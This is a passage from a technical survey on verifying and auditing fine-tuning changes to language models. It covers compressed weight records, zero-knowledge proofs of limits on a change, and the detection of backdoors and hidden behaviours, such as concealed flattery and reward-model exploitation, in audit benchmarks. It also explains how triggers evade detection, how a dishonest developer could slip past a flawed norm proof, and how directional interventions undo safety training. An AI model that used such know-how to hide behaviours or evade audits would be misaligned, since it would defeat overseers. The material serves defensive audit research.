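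Cheng and colleagues describe related methods, including PRANC, which represents an entire network as a weighted sum of random networks and stores only the coefficients of the sum. Developers must choose these methods before training, so the methods can't produce a short record for a model that somebody has already fine-tuned in the ordinary way.

### Exact records of ordinary training

Rounding shortens exact records of reinforcement learning updates because it leaves most stored weights unchanged. *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to send updated weights from the machines that train a model to those that generate its answers. In a 30-billion-weight model, only about 0.6% of the 16-bit weights changed at each step, and only 0.07% changed in a coarser 8-bit format. Sending only the positions and new values of the changed weights, with lossless compression, made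 updates 60 to 101 times smaller for models with 8 to 671 billion weights.

*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* describes a similar system. Its updates for a 7-billion-weight model averaged 108 megabytes, compared with 14 gigabytes for the full weights, and checksums confirmed that every rebuilt copy was identical. The system stores each changed weight's new value, so the receiver overwrites the old value without arithmetic. This avoids the mismatches between machines that affect seed-based records.

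These figures are for single steps. At 108 megabytes per step, 400 steps would produce 43 gigabytes of updates, about three times the size of the model. This history would let an auditor inspect every intermediate version, but it isn't a compact record of the overall change.

Recording only the difference between the first and last versions takes less space than recording every step, partly because the same weights tend to change repeatedly. In the *SparseRL-Sync* measurements, about three quarters of the weights that changed at the tenth step had already changed at an earlier one. Mukherjee and colleagues found that a whole reinforcement learning run typically changes 5–30% of the weights. For a 7.6-billion-weight model, storing which weights changed and their new 16-bit values would take about 1 to 5.4 gigabytes before any further compression. Supervised fine-tuning changes most of the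 weights, so this approach saves little or nothing in that case.

### Smaller records of a slightly different model

Much shorter records are possible if the rebuilt model only has to behave similarly. BitDelta, from Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *BitDelta*, keeps one bit for each weight to record whether it rose or fell, and one number for each matrix to record the average size of the changes. For the two-by-two difference from the first section, this gives

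$$\begin{bmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 4 & 5 \end{bmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; 3 \times \begin{bmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

The average size of the changes is 3, and the method treats a change of zero as a fall. BitDelta then briefly adjusts the per-matrix numbers so that the rebuilt model's outputs match those of the fine-tuned model on ordinary web text. For Llama 2-7B, the record takes 1.24 gigabytes, while the full model takes 13.48.

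Liu and colleagues compared this with keeping only the strongest singular directions of the difference. At rank 128, that takes about as much space as BitDelta:

| Llama 2-7B | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 13.6 | 39.0 | – |
| Fine-tuned (Chat) | 22.7 | 45.3 | 6.56 |
| BitDelta | 20.2 | 45.0 | 6.47 |
| Strongest 128 directions | 11.8 | 43.3 | 5.85 |
| Strongest 16 directions | 5.1 | 42.4 | 4.99 |

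Both low-rank versions did worse than the untrained base on GSM8K, a school mathematics test. The rank-128 version scored 17.8 before Liu and colleagues tuned it to match the fine-tuned model's outputs. These low scores fit the evidence that full fine-tuning leaves a long tail of weak directions. The low-rank versions represent a few directions well and drop the rest, while BitDelta roughly represents every entry of the change.

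BitDelta works less well on newer models that have had more fine-tuning. In *D-QRELO*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the same 8-billion-weight model on between 100,000 and 14 million mathematics examples. The average change in a weight was more than four times as large with the biggest dataset, and the changes had higher entropy, so they took more bits to describe. On five heavily fine-tuned models, BitDelta lost 56% of performance on average. The new method, D-QRELO, applies the one-bit step and then stores the strongest singular directions of the remaining error. It lost 6%, but its record was an eighth of the full model's size, twice as large as BitDelta's.

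D-QRELO's average loss hides both improvements and declines. On one 30-billion-weight model, the rebuilt version scored slightly higher than the original on general knowledge and instruction following, but lower on programming. The rebuilt version is a different model, so an audit of one may not apply to the other. A hidden behaviour might disappear during compression or survive it, and accuracy tests wouldn't show which. The developer can avoid this problem by releasing the compressed version as the product. The compressed file is then an exact record of the model people use, provided everyone rebuilds it with the same arithmetic.

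### Copying the behaviour

A developer could also train a small adapter to imitate the finished model. Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, did this for four models that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning. They attached a rank-32 LoRA adapter to each base model and trained it to reproduce the finished model's next-token probabilities on 100 mathematics problems. The adapters had 0.27–0.49% as many parameters as the base models, and the base models with adapters matched the finished models' accuracy on two mathematics tests.

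Akgül and colleagues show that a small change to the weights can produce mathematical performance similar to that from reinforcement learning. They conclude that the correction made by reinforcement learning is low-dimensional, but their experiment doesn't measure that correction, which may have high rank and affect many more weights. The adapter is a complete record only of the small change. If the original model had a backdoor whose trigger didn't appear in the 100 problems, the copy would probably match its accuracy without having the backdoor, and an auditor who examined the copy would find nothing wrong.

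Akgül and colleagues also compared the base and finished models one token at a time. The models' top-ranked tokens differed at only 1–4% of positions, mostly where the base model was already uncertain. With the finished model's top-ranked token substituted at those positions, the base model matched the finished model's accuracy exactly. The set-up almost guarantees this match, because both models always output their top-ranked token, so correcting every disagreement makes the base model reproduce the finished model's answer. The low rate of disagreement is more informative, but it applies only to the mathematics problems in the test.

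### What a short description guarantees

A model with a short description has less room to memorise its training examples, and this leads to a guarantee about its accuracy on new ones. Suppose a recipe can produce N models, and the developer picks one after seeing how they do on m training problems. For any single model chosen in advance, the probability that its measured accuracy exceeds its true accuracy by more than t is at most $e^{-2mt^2}$. The probability that this happens to *any* of the N models is at most N times larger. If the record has b bits, then N is at most 2ᵇ, and with probability 1 − δ

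$$\text{true accuracy} \;\ge\; \text{measured accuracy} - \sqrt{\frac{b \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

With 7,500 training problems and 95% confidence, a 16-bit record guarantees that true accuracy is at most 3.1 percentage points below the measured value. For a 208-bit record, the margin is 9.9 points. Above about 21,600 bits, or 2.7 kilobytes, the margin exceeds 100 points and the formula no longer gives any guarantee. A record of all 7.6 billion weights would take about 122 billion bits, more than five million times that limit.

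Zhu and colleagues had to extend this argument because language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can answer one problem correctly and then get it wrong. For right-or-wrong scores, with n answers sampled for each problem, their margin is

$$\left(1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\right)\sqrt{\frac{b \ln 2 + 2\ln b + \ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

The extra terms account for the random answers and for records of different lengths. For the mathematics model, the record had 7,726 bits and there were 456,285 training problems with 64 answers each, so the formula gives a margin of about 8.6 points. Measuring accuracy on a random 4,096 of the problems, to save computing time, adds 2.2 points. For writing database queries, with 2.5 million training examples, the total margin was about 6 points even though the record was slightly longer.

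The method of training doesn't affect the bound. Zhu and colleagues had to count only the bits in their small adapter, not those in the larger adapter it was trained to imitate. The developer can search as widely as they like, as long as the final model has a short description under a recipe fixed in advance.

An auditor with fresh test problems doesn't need the compression bound. Zhu and colleagues also prove a bound for problems that played no part in choosing the model, and it doesn't depend on the length of the record. With 4,096 fresh problems and 64 answers to each, the margin is about 2.4 points, however complicated the change was. The compression bound is mainly useful when all the available problems went into training, or when the auditor can't be sure that the developer kept the test problems separate.

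Both bounds concern average accuracy on problems like those in the sample. If a trigger appears in one of every million prompts and the model always fails when it does, average accuracy falls by 0.0001 percentage points. A guarantee with a margin of several points can't rule out such a trigger, and an attacker who knows it can use it as often as they like. The harm may also not affect the score at all. In the database task, for example, the model earns full marks if its final query returns the right result, whatever else it did before that.

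## Can a developer prove that a change stayed within a declared limit?

An auditor who checks a complete record of a change has to rebuild the new weights, and therefore sees them. A developer who keeps the weights secret needs another way to show that a change was limited. Shang and Chen proposed *succinct model difference proofs* for this purpose in April 2026. "Succinct" means that the proof stays short and quick to check even for a very large model. *Fine-Tuning Integrity* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) later revised the protocols, the security arguments and the experiments.

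The provider of the base model commits to the original weights, and the fine-tuner commits to the new ones and supplies the proof. The verifier, perhaps a regulator, sets a policy before fine-tuning begins. For each matrix, the policy can limit the rank of the weight difference, the number of weights that change, or the *Frobenius norm* of the difference, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For a LoRA adapter, the natural limit is the adapter's own rank. Shang and Chen suggest running some honest fine-tunes and setting the norm limit at two to three times the norm they produce.

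### The rank proof

A matrix has rank at most r exactly when it is the sum of r matrices of rank 1, each of which is a column multiplied by a row. The protocol turns this into a statement about polynomials, because two different polynomials agree at only a small share of points. The entry in row i and column j, counting from zero, becomes the coefficient of XⁱYʲ. A rank-1 weight difference then splits into two factors:

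$$\begin{bmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 4 \end{bmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; 1 + 2X + 2Y + 4XY = (1 + 2X)(1 + 2Y)$$

The verifier chooses random values for X and Y only after the developer has committed to the base matrix, the new matrix and the two factors. At X = 3 and Y = 5, the difference between the matrices gives 1 + 6 + 10 + 60 = 77, and the factors give 7 × 11 = 77.

Suppose the developer secretly changes the 4 to a 5. The matrix now has rank 2, so no pair of factors can reproduce it. The old factors leave a remainder of XY, and at the same point the difference gives 92 instead of 77. Other factors would leave a different nonzero remainder.

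The arithmetic is modulo a large prime number q, so numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. If q were 7, XY would be zero at 13 of the 49 possible points, and the cheat would succeed about a quarter of the time. For a 4096 × 4096 matrix and a 256-bit prime, the cheat's chance of success is below 2⁻²⁴³. To prove a rank of at most 8, the developer commits to eight pairs of factors. A hash of the commitments can replace the verifier's random choice, so the developer can publish the proof as a single file.

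The protocol as written leaks a little information about the secret weights. The developer discloses the value of each polynomial at the random point, and the value for the new matrix depends on those weights, so anyone who guessed the whole matrix could use it to confirm the guess. To fix this, the developer would keep the values inside commitments and prove only that the equation holds between them.

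### Proving that few weights changed

To prove that at most k weights changed, the developer commits to a claimed weight difference and to a list of flags marking which weights changed, with one flag per weight. Zero-knowledge proofs establish that at most k flags are set and that the claimed difference is zero wherever a flag is not set. A separate check, using a random weighted sum, tests whether the claimed difference is the real one.

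For example, a developer might claim to have added 3 to the first weight of a four-weight model, but have also added 2 to the last. The verifier picks a random multiplier for each weight, say 2, 5, 1 and 4. Multiplied by these, the real changes add up to 2 × 3 + 4 × 2 = 14, and the claimed changes add up to 2 × 3 = 6. The sums would agree only if the last multiplier were zero, which has a probability of 1 in q.

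### What the prototypes measured

In the April version, the proof for one matrix with a rank limit of 8 is 4 to 10 kilobytes. The complete proof for a 7-billion-weight model is 3.8 megabytes. Producing it took 8.2 minutes on a data-centre graphics processor, and checking it took 310 milliseconds.

The last figure, 310 milliseconds, is hard to reconcile with the others. Shang and Chen write that the complete proof combines thousands of proofs for separate blocks of weights, and that each takes 5 to 14 milliseconds to check. Checking a thousand of them one after another would take at least 5 seconds. The paper does say that batching and other optimisations made checking 7.8 times faster. If the single-block times don't include that speedup, 310 milliseconds would be enough to check about 170 to 480 blocks. That range includes the 224 large matrices in the layers of a LLaMA-style model of this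 size, but it is well short of thousands of blocks. Checking in parallel on the test machine's 32 processor cores could also explain the figure, though the paper doesn't mention it.

The revised version replaces the 7-billion-weight test with GPT-2, which has 124 million weights. The proof is 1.7 megabytes and takes 6.2 minutes to produce on one processor core and 10.5 milliseconds to check. The rank proof for a single matrix stays at 2.2 kilobytes whether the matrix is 1,024 or 8,192 entries wide, while the time to produce it grows with the number of entries. But this prototype only simulates the polynomial commitments, so its time of 0.02 milliseconds for checking a rank proof does not measure the real cryptography, which took 5 milliseconds in the April version.

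Shang and colleagues also simulated cheating. The rank proof rejected all 500 rank-16 changes that were declared as rank 8, and the sparse proof rejected all 500 changes that altered 500 weights but were declared as altering 100. These results match the mathematical predictions, but the results for the norm proof do not.

### The norm proof does not enforce its limit

To check the norm of the weight difference, the verifier picks plus or minus at random for each weight. The developer multiplies each entry of the difference by its sign, adds up the results, and proves that the total, called a *projection*, is below a threshold. They repeat this m times with new signs.

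The two-by-two difference from the first section, with entries 3, 0, 4 and 5, shows why projections measure size. Depending on the signs, the total is 12, 6, 4 or 2, or the negative of one of these, all equally likely. The squares of these totals average 50, which is also the sum of the squared entries. The two are equal for any matrix, so a typical projection is about as large as the Frobenius norm.

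The April version instead bounds the projections using the *spectral norm*, which is the largest singular value. The Frobenius norm is larger by a factor equal to the square root of the stable rank. An honest difference with a stable rank of 300 would therefore produce projections about 17 times as large as the bound assumes. The revised version corrects this, but its threshold is still far too generous. For a limit ε and a permitted error probability δ, the threshold is

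$$\tau = \varepsilon\sqrt{2\ln(2m/\delta)}$$

With 100 projections and δ = 2⁻³⁰, or about one in a billion, the threshold is 7.2 times the limit. It has to be well above the limit because an honest developer must pass all 100 checks, but this also makes it easier for a dishonest developer to pass. The April version states that the test rejects any difference more than 10% over the limit, with an error probability below 2⁻³⁰. However, the inequality that sets the threshold implies that the chance of catching a 10% excess is at most about one in ten million. A change spread evenly over many weights would have to be about 2.7 times the limit to fail half the time, and 5.5 times the limit to fail as reliably as claimed.

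Changing a single weight is an even easier way to cheat. Every projection then equals plus or minus the same number, so a change of up to 7.2 times the limit always passes. Extra projections don't help, since they repeat that number and raise the threshold.

The revised security argument uses an inequality in the wrong direction. The inequality puts an upper bound on the probability that a projection exceeds the threshold, which protects honest developers. The argument treats this as a lower bound, which it would need to show that the test catches dishonest developers.

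Shang and colleagues report that the norm proof rejected 498 of 500 changes that were 1.5 times the limit. But with their stated δ of 0.005 and the 40 projections used in their benchmarks, the threshold is 4.4 times the limit, and the proof should reject only about 63 of those changes. The experiment must have used a different threshold or test from the one in the paper.

### Tests that would enforce a norm limit

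The verifier could add up the squares of the projections instead of checking each one. *Secure and Verifiable Data Collaboration with Low-Cost Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2023) uses this test when many parties train a model together without trusting each other. It replaces the random signs with random numbers from a normal distribution. The sum of k squared projections, divided by the squared norm, then follows a chi-square distribution. Because this distribution is known exactly, the verifier can choose a threshold with known probabilities of wrongly accepting or rejecting a change. The developer proves that the sum is below the threshold without revealing the projections.

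This repairs the proof but makes it larger and slower. It takes about 8,000 projections to accept a change exactly at the limit and reject one 10% above it, each with an error probability of 2⁻³⁰. In the revised prototype, 40 projections for a 4096 × 4096 matrix produce a 67-kilobyte proof in 19 seconds. If proof size and time grew in proportion to the number of projections, each matrix would need 13 megabytes and about an hour. A regulator who only wants to catch large excesses could use far fewer projections. With 100, the sum-of-squares test would reliably reject changes about 2.4 times the limit.

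Exact tests are also possible. *Armadillo* (2025) uses the fact that every non-negative whole number is the sum of four squares. The developer scales the weights to whole numbers and commits to four more numbers whose squares add up to the squared limit minus the squared norm. If the squared limit is 60 and the squared norm is 50, the difference is 10, or 3² + 1² + 0² + 0². If the squared limit is 49 instead, the difference is −1, which cannot be a sum of squares. In arithmetic modulo a prime, however, a dishonest developer could still find four such numbers. Modulo 7, −1 is the same as 6, which is 2² + 1² + 1² + 0². The developer must therefore also prove that the numbers are too small to wrap around. *PINE* (2023), in which several servers each hold a share of the data, uses a randomised test for wraparound when it checks a sum of squared entries.

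### Do short proofs require a simple change?

Both versions contain a theorem that a short proof is possible only if the change has some structure, such as low rank. According to the theorem, if a policy lets the developer change up to a fixed share of the weights in any pattern, the proof must grow in proportion to the size of the model. The theorem doesn't apply to the situation the protocols are designed for. If it did, it would seriously limit what auditors could ask for.

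In the April version of the theorem, the verifier has both sets of weights, so it can subtract one from the other and count the changes without any proof. In the revised argument, Alice has the base weights and Bob has the new ones. Alice runs the prover's program and sends Bob the result. This is meant to show that the proof can't be short, because Bob can't work out from a short message how many entries differ. But Alice can't run the prover's program, because it needs both sets of weights as input and she has only one.

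The theorem also leaves out commitments and requires security against a cheat with unlimited computing power. The actual protocols use commitments and are secure only against cheats with realistic computing power. Under those conditions, general-purpose proof systems can produce short proofs for any statement that a computer can check efficiently. The revised paper even measures one, Groth16, on the norm limit. The proof is 192 bytes for both matrix sizes tested, much shorter than the 67 kilobytes of the special-purpose norm proof. (The April version had put a general-purpose proof for the whole 7-billion-weight model at over a gigabyte.)

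Structure reduces the developer's work. For a 4096 × 4096 matrix, the Groth16 proof takes about 11 hours to produce and the norm proof takes 19 seconds. The norm proof is faster partly because it checks much less than claimed.

A change can also have useful structure without having low rank or altering few weights. For example, adjusting one number through the dense random map of Li, Farkhoor and colleagues produces a change that has a very short description but would exceed both the rank limit and the limit on changed weights. A developer could prove that a change has this structure by fixing the random map before training, committing to the trained numbers, and using a random weighted sum to show that they account for the whole change. Neither version of the paper includes such a proof.

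### Rounding breaks the rank proof

The rank proof tests exact rank, so it rejects a matrix if even a tiny error in one entry raises the rank above the declared limit. An honest developer who trains a rank-8 adapter, adds it to the base weights and stores the sum in 16 bits will usually fail the test, because rounding can turn a low-rank change into a sparse one of much higher rank.

*Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan, 2026) measured how rounding affects an adapter for a 120-billion-weight model. The median change to a weight was 1.5% of the gap between neighbouring 16-bit values. After rounding, only 2.6% of the weights in the adapted matrices had changed, and the stored difference had 34% of the norm of the trained one. Its direction also changed, and its cosine similarity to the trained change was only about 0.26. Merging the same adapter into a release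 with 8-bit and 4-bit weights preserved 7% of the norm.

If the changed weights are scattered irregularly, the stored difference for a 4096 × 4096 matrix almost certainly has a rank in the thousands. Shang and colleagues report that the adapted matrices of their GPT-2 model had an "effective rank" of exactly 8 and passed the polynomial test. Measures of effective rank normally leave out very weak directions, but the polynomial test counts them. In a real deployment, the developer would therefore have to store the sum without rounding.

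A limit on the number of changed weights would still work after rounding, because it can be checked by comparing the stored values directly. But proofs of this kind grow with the number of changes. The revised prototype produces a 15-kilobyte proof for 100 changed weights and a 30-kilobyte proof for 200. At that rate, a proof for changes to 2.6% of a 4096 × 4096 matrix would take about 65 megabytes, roughly twice the size of the matrix itself.

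The policy could instead allow a low-rank change plus a remainder for rounding error, but the remainder would have to be large for an adapter like the one Sandha and colleagues measured. Their figures imply that the rounding error has nearly the same norm as the trained change and almost three times the norm of the stored change. A dishonest developer could use that allowance to make an undeclared change.

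A stricter option would be to prove that each stored weight is the correctly rounded sum of the base weight and the adapter's change. This would rule out any other change, but the proof has to cover the rounding of every weight. The simplest solution is to keep the adapter separate from the base weights. If the developer commits to the adapter's two thin matrices, their shape limits the rank, so no rank proof is necessary. The verifier then only has to confirm that the developer runs the committed base model with the committed adapter and nothing else.

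### Proving that the declared training took place

A limit on the weight difference doesn't show how the developer produced that difference. Other protocols are meant to prove that a declared training run took place, and the oldest of them avoid computationally intensive cryptography. In *proof-of-learning*, introduced in 2021, the developer saves intermediate models and records the data used to train from each one to the next. The verifier repeats some of these stretches and compares the results with the saved models.

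Such records turned out to be easy to forge. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, created valid records with much less computation than training requires, by adjusting data points so that they appeared to lead to a given model. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, concluded that nobody can build a provably secure version without a better understanding of how optimisation works in deep learning. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed robustness to forgery as unsolved.

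*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes how a developer could prove which data produced a model. The developer commits to the random seed before training. A model also temporarily fits recently seen examples unusually well, which helps the verifier check whether a particular example was used in training. These checks caught all the attacks on proof-of-learning known at the time, but they may not catch new ones.

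A trusted auditor can also repeat the entire run, provided both parties' hardware rounds numbers the same way. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports that training and auditing took 6 seconds per step in its comparison. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites about 15 minutes per step for a zero-knowledge proof of training a small image classifier. But the auditor has to see the data and the model, which a zero-knowledge proof would keep secret.

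LoRA makes zero-knowledge proofs of training feasible for language models, but the proofs are still slow to produce. In *zkLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved single training steps, each on one example, for models with 3 to 13 billion weights. Each proof took 122 to 249 seconds to produce and less than 4 seconds to check. Computing the commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds. If the developer had to recompute the proof and the commitments for every example, one pass through 1,000 examples with the slowest model would take about nine days.

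Having few adjustable numbers in the adapter doesn't make the proof small, because every training step passes the example forward through the full model and error signals back through it, and the proof has to cover all these calculations. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving a LoRA step takes about a thousand times as long as the step itself. It also lists a faster system, from *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025), which takes 17 to 31 seconds per step on two to four graphics processors, combines the steps into one certificate and ties the run to a committed dataset. Xia, Xu and Wang couldn't give a model size for this system, so it is hard to compare with zkLoRA.

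Liang and colleagues have the developer prove what the finished model scores on a test, rather than prove how it was trained. The developer commits to the model before the auditor chooses the test text, so the developer can't adapt the model to the test. The auditor can choose a score for accuracy, fairness or safety, and the amount of computation needed doesn't depend on how long the training lasted. The proof applies to a copy of the model with weights rounded to whole numbers, which may behave slightly differently from the version that users get.

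| Method | What the verifier learns | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Difference proofs (Shang and Chen) | The change met a limit on rank or number of changed weights | 8.2 minutes for a 7-billion-weight model |
| Repeating the run (*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*) | The declared training gives this model | 6 seconds per step; the auditor sees everything |
| Proof of LoRA training (Liao and colleagues) | Each step followed the declared procedure | 2 to 4 minutes per example, plus commitments |
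| Proof of a test score (Liang and colleagues) | The committed model gets this score | 131 seconds for the main operations on 512 tokens, at 13 billion weights |

A difference proof takes less computation than proving a whole training run because the developer makes it only once, however many steps the training took. But it doesn't restrict the training data, so a developer could train on poisoned examples and still meet the limit. A proof of training would show that the developer used the committed dataset, but an auditor would still need a way to check it for poisoned examples.

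## What can an auditor read from the strongest directions of a weight difference?

An auditor often has neither the training data nor any idea what behaviour to look for, but can compute the whole weight difference, ΔW, if they have both the original and fine-tuned models. A natural starting point is the strongest singular directions of ΔW, because fine-tuning puts far more energy into them than would be expected by chance. Each direction is only a long list of numbers, so the auditor needs some way to connect it to behaviour.

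### Turning directions into words

A language model chooses its next token by comparing its final internal list of numbers with a stored list for every token in its vocabulary. The closest matches get the highest scores. An auditor can put a singular direction through the same step and see which tokens score highest.

*From LoRA to Language* (2026) tried this on three adapters trained to play ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. For every adapter, most of the game's command words came top of the list for some layer, direction and sign, so this result didn't distinguish one adapter from another. The model has 28 layers, the test used two matrices in each, and a singular direction has no preferred sign, so the auditor has to read it both ways. Reading only the strongest direction of each matrix therefore gives 112 lists of words. An auditor has many chances to find a particular word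 in that many lists, but can't tell which list matters without knowing which word to look for.

### Directions as alarms

Zhong and Raghunathan's method, WeightWatch, measures how closely the model's *activations* (the lists of numbers it computes while processing text) align with each direction, without translating the directions. When a text produces an unusual alignment, the model may be using something it learned in fine-tuning.

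In each layer, the method examines the two matrices through which the attention block and the feed-forward block add their results to the *residual stream*, the running list of numbers that all the layers read and add to. Sehanobish and Lovering found that LoRA's changes to these two matrices were especially concentrated in a few directions, which gives some independent support for choosing them.

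Zhong and Raghunathan keep the 20 strongest output directions of each matrix's difference, which makes 1,280 directions in a model with 32 layers. They calculate the cosine similarity between each direction and the activation at every token of ordinary traffic, and record the lowest and highest values so far for each direction. If any token in a new input has a similarity outside the range for any direction, the system flags the input and widens that range to include the new value.

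Suppose the similarity to one direction has stayed between −0.08 and 0.11 over thousands of chats, and then a prompt with a secret trigger produces 0.35. The system flags the prompt and extends the range to 0.35, so the same value won't raise an alarm again. Someone therefore has to investigate the first alarm, and the traffic used to set the ranges must not already contain the trigger.

The false alarms become rarer over time. After n − 1 normal inputs, the next one has a 1 in n chance of setting a new maximum for a given direction, and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the probability of a false alarm is therefore at most about

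$$\frac{2t}{n}$$

For 1,280 directions, this bound falls to 1% after 256,000 inputs. The true rate can be much lower, because one unusual input may fall outside many ranges and the bound counts each separately. The argument assumes that future traffic resembles past traffic.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested the method on backdoored models that comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. They also tested it on models after *unlearning*, which is training meant to remove knowledge or abilities. For these models, the method had to flag questions about the removed material.

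| Model | Relevant completions flagged | False alarms on ordinary chats |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, LoRA (five trigger types) | 67–100% | 0.20–0.42% |
| Backdoor, full fine-tuning (three trigger types) | 56–99% | 0.97–1.04% |
| Backdoor, poisoned reinforcement learning | 99.8% | 0.70% |
| Unlearned Harry Potter | 91% | 1.79% |
| Unlearned hazardous biology and hacking | 36% | 0.74% |
| Unlearned harmful answers ("circuit breaker") | 95% | 0.90% |

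Detection scores were perfect for four of the five LoRA backdoors. The exception used "2024" and "OpenAI" among its trigger words, and Zhong and Raghunathan think its score was lower because these words are common in ordinary chats. Detection improved a lot when they repeated the run with other words. An attacker could choose a common trigger word to exploit this, but the backdoor would then also activate for ordinary users, and simple testing would be more likely to expose it. Detection was also weaker for full fine-tuning, which is more worrying because an attacker needs no special trigger to benefit from it.

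In one of the models trained with poisoned reinforcement learning, a single direction cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it, whether or not the request was harmful. This direction was the twelfth strongest in its matrix, so an auditor who kept only the top few would have missed it. Principal component analysis of the activations also separated the prompts when the data included 313 harmful prompts with the trigger, but not when it included only 10, and a real auditor may have no such prompts.

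The directions do more than correlate with the behaviour. At each layer, an auditor can remove the part of an activation a that lies along a direction u:

$$a' = a - (a \cdot u)\,u$$

In one unlearned model, interventions along these directions recovered 77% of the original score on hazardous biology and 39% of the original score on hacking. On the circuit-breaker model, an intervention combined with a short addition to the prompt raised the success rate of harmful requests from 9.6% to 82%. These results are good evidence that the directions help control the behaviour, but they also mean anyone with both sets of weights can use the method to undo safety training.

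### Reading the extreme conversations

The same measurements can help an auditor examine a model before release. Zhong and Raghunathan ran real and synthetic chats through three models, OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They then read the chats that produced the highest or lowest similarity to some direction.

Attempts to bypass safety rules were common among the extremes for all three models. The extremes for OLMo and Qwen also included many requests to write prompts for image generators such as Midjourney. Marketing plans appeared for OLMo and Llama, and equations to solve appeared for Llama. OLMo's training data is public, and Zhong and Raghunathan traced the model's unexpected topics to ShareGPT, a collection of chats that users shared online.

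All three models processed the same conversations, so differences between them must come from the models. The word "Midjourney" appeared in 1.6% of OLMo's extreme conversations, 1.0% of Qwen's and 0.5% of Llama's. "Equation" appeared in 1.1% of Llama's and 0.5% of both OLMo's and Qwen's. Zhong and Raghunathan also report a focus on Chinese political ideology in Qwen, but their word counts barely support it. The Chinese word for socialism appeared in 15 of Qwen's extreme conversations, 11 of OLMo's and 10 of Llama's.

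This kind of audit can find only behaviour that the sample conversations bring out. If none of them contains a backdoor's trigger, the backdoor won't produce an extreme value. WeightWatch can therefore catch the first use of an unknown trigger in a deployed model, but it can't show beforehand that the model has no backdoor.

### Questioning a stripped-down model

A more drastic approach is to discard everything except the strongest direction of each matrix and question the resulting model. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) calls this *rank truncation* and tests it on AuditBench, a benchmark of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or covert loyalty to a country. The benchmark's creators taught each behaviour with either synthetic documents that describe it or transcripts that demonstrate it. They then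 used one of two methods to train the model not to reveal it, so there are four models for each behaviour.

The auditor adds the strongest rank-1 piece of each matrix's difference to the base model, then asks the new model 15 questions about any unusual habits. GPT-5 reads the answers and makes ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. The audit succeeds if another model judges that one of the guesses is right.

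One of the AuditBench models gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback but treats everyone else normally. When an auditor asked the full model about its quirks, it gave a bland answer about hedging too much. The rank-1 version answered that it might be too agreeable with people with certain professional affiliations, and suggested testing this by posing first as an AI researcher and then as an ordinary user.

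Rank truncation succeeded in 85–98% of attempts with models trained on documents, but in only 18–38% with models trained on transcripts. Ordinary prompting succeeded about 40% of the time with the transcript models, so truncation gave no advantage there.

The investigator also struggled with a model that had more hidden behaviours. Researchers had trained this model to exploit 52 supposed biases in a reward model, the system that scores answers during training. One of these biases favoured numbers with a decimal place, as in "August has 31.0 days". The investigator could make only ten guesses, so it could identify at most ten biases. At rank 1 it identified none. At ranks 2 and 3 it identified three, and it raised a possible link to reward models only at rank 3. An auditor can't know in advance which rank to use, but trying several takes little computation.

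### Does the strongest direction hold the behaviour?

The researchers who developed rank truncation suggest that the strongest direction holds the planted behaviour and the weaker ones hold the training that conceals it. If so, removing the weaker directions would leave a model that still has the planted behaviour but no longer hides it. They call this idea speculative and haven't tested it directly.

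One direction could plausibly hold a behaviour. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) compared the vectors that several single-layer adapters added to a model's activations at 20 tokens of training text and 20 tokens of an unrelated passage. For each adapter, nearly all the vectors pointed the same way or exactly the opposite way, so the adapter was in effect adding one fixed direction in varying amounts. One direction also tends to dominate in the AuditBench adapters trained on documents, where most matrices have a stable rank between 1 and 2. The adapters trained on transcripts are less concentrated.

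But singular value decomposition has no information about which training stage produced which change. It always returns directions at right angles to each other, and two lessons need not be at right angles. Suppose one stage teaches a behaviour that turns the input (1, 0) into (5, 0), and another teaches concealment that turns (0, 1) into (3, 4). The decomposition of the combined change is

$$\begin{bmatrix} 5 & 3 \\ 0 & 4 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 4 & 4 \\ 2 & 2 \end{bmatrix} + \begin{bmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -2 & 2 \end{bmatrix}$$

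The stronger piece maps both inputs to (4, 2), the average of the two lessons. Keeping only that piece would preserve neither the behaviour nor the concealment in its original form.

The gap between documents and transcripts may also have a simpler explanation. Before the concealment training, the document models revealed their behaviour 59% of the time when asked, and the transcript models only 10.5% of the time. Training on descriptions of a behaviour teaches a model to describe it, which training on examples of the behaviour may not do. Even if truncation removed the concealment perfectly, most transcript models would still be unable to answer the question.

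*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* also describes adversarial decoding, a method that doesn't use the weight difference directly. It compares the scores that the fine-tuned model and a reference model give to possible next tokens, and exaggerates the difference while generating text. It performed as well as rank truncation. The hidden behaviour must therefore be easy to recover in other ways, and good results from truncation don't show that the behaviour has its own direction. Shrinking the whole adapter instead of truncating it would be a useful control. If that worked equally well, the explanation would be that truncation weakens the concealment, rather than that it separates directions.

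### Training a model to describe its own change

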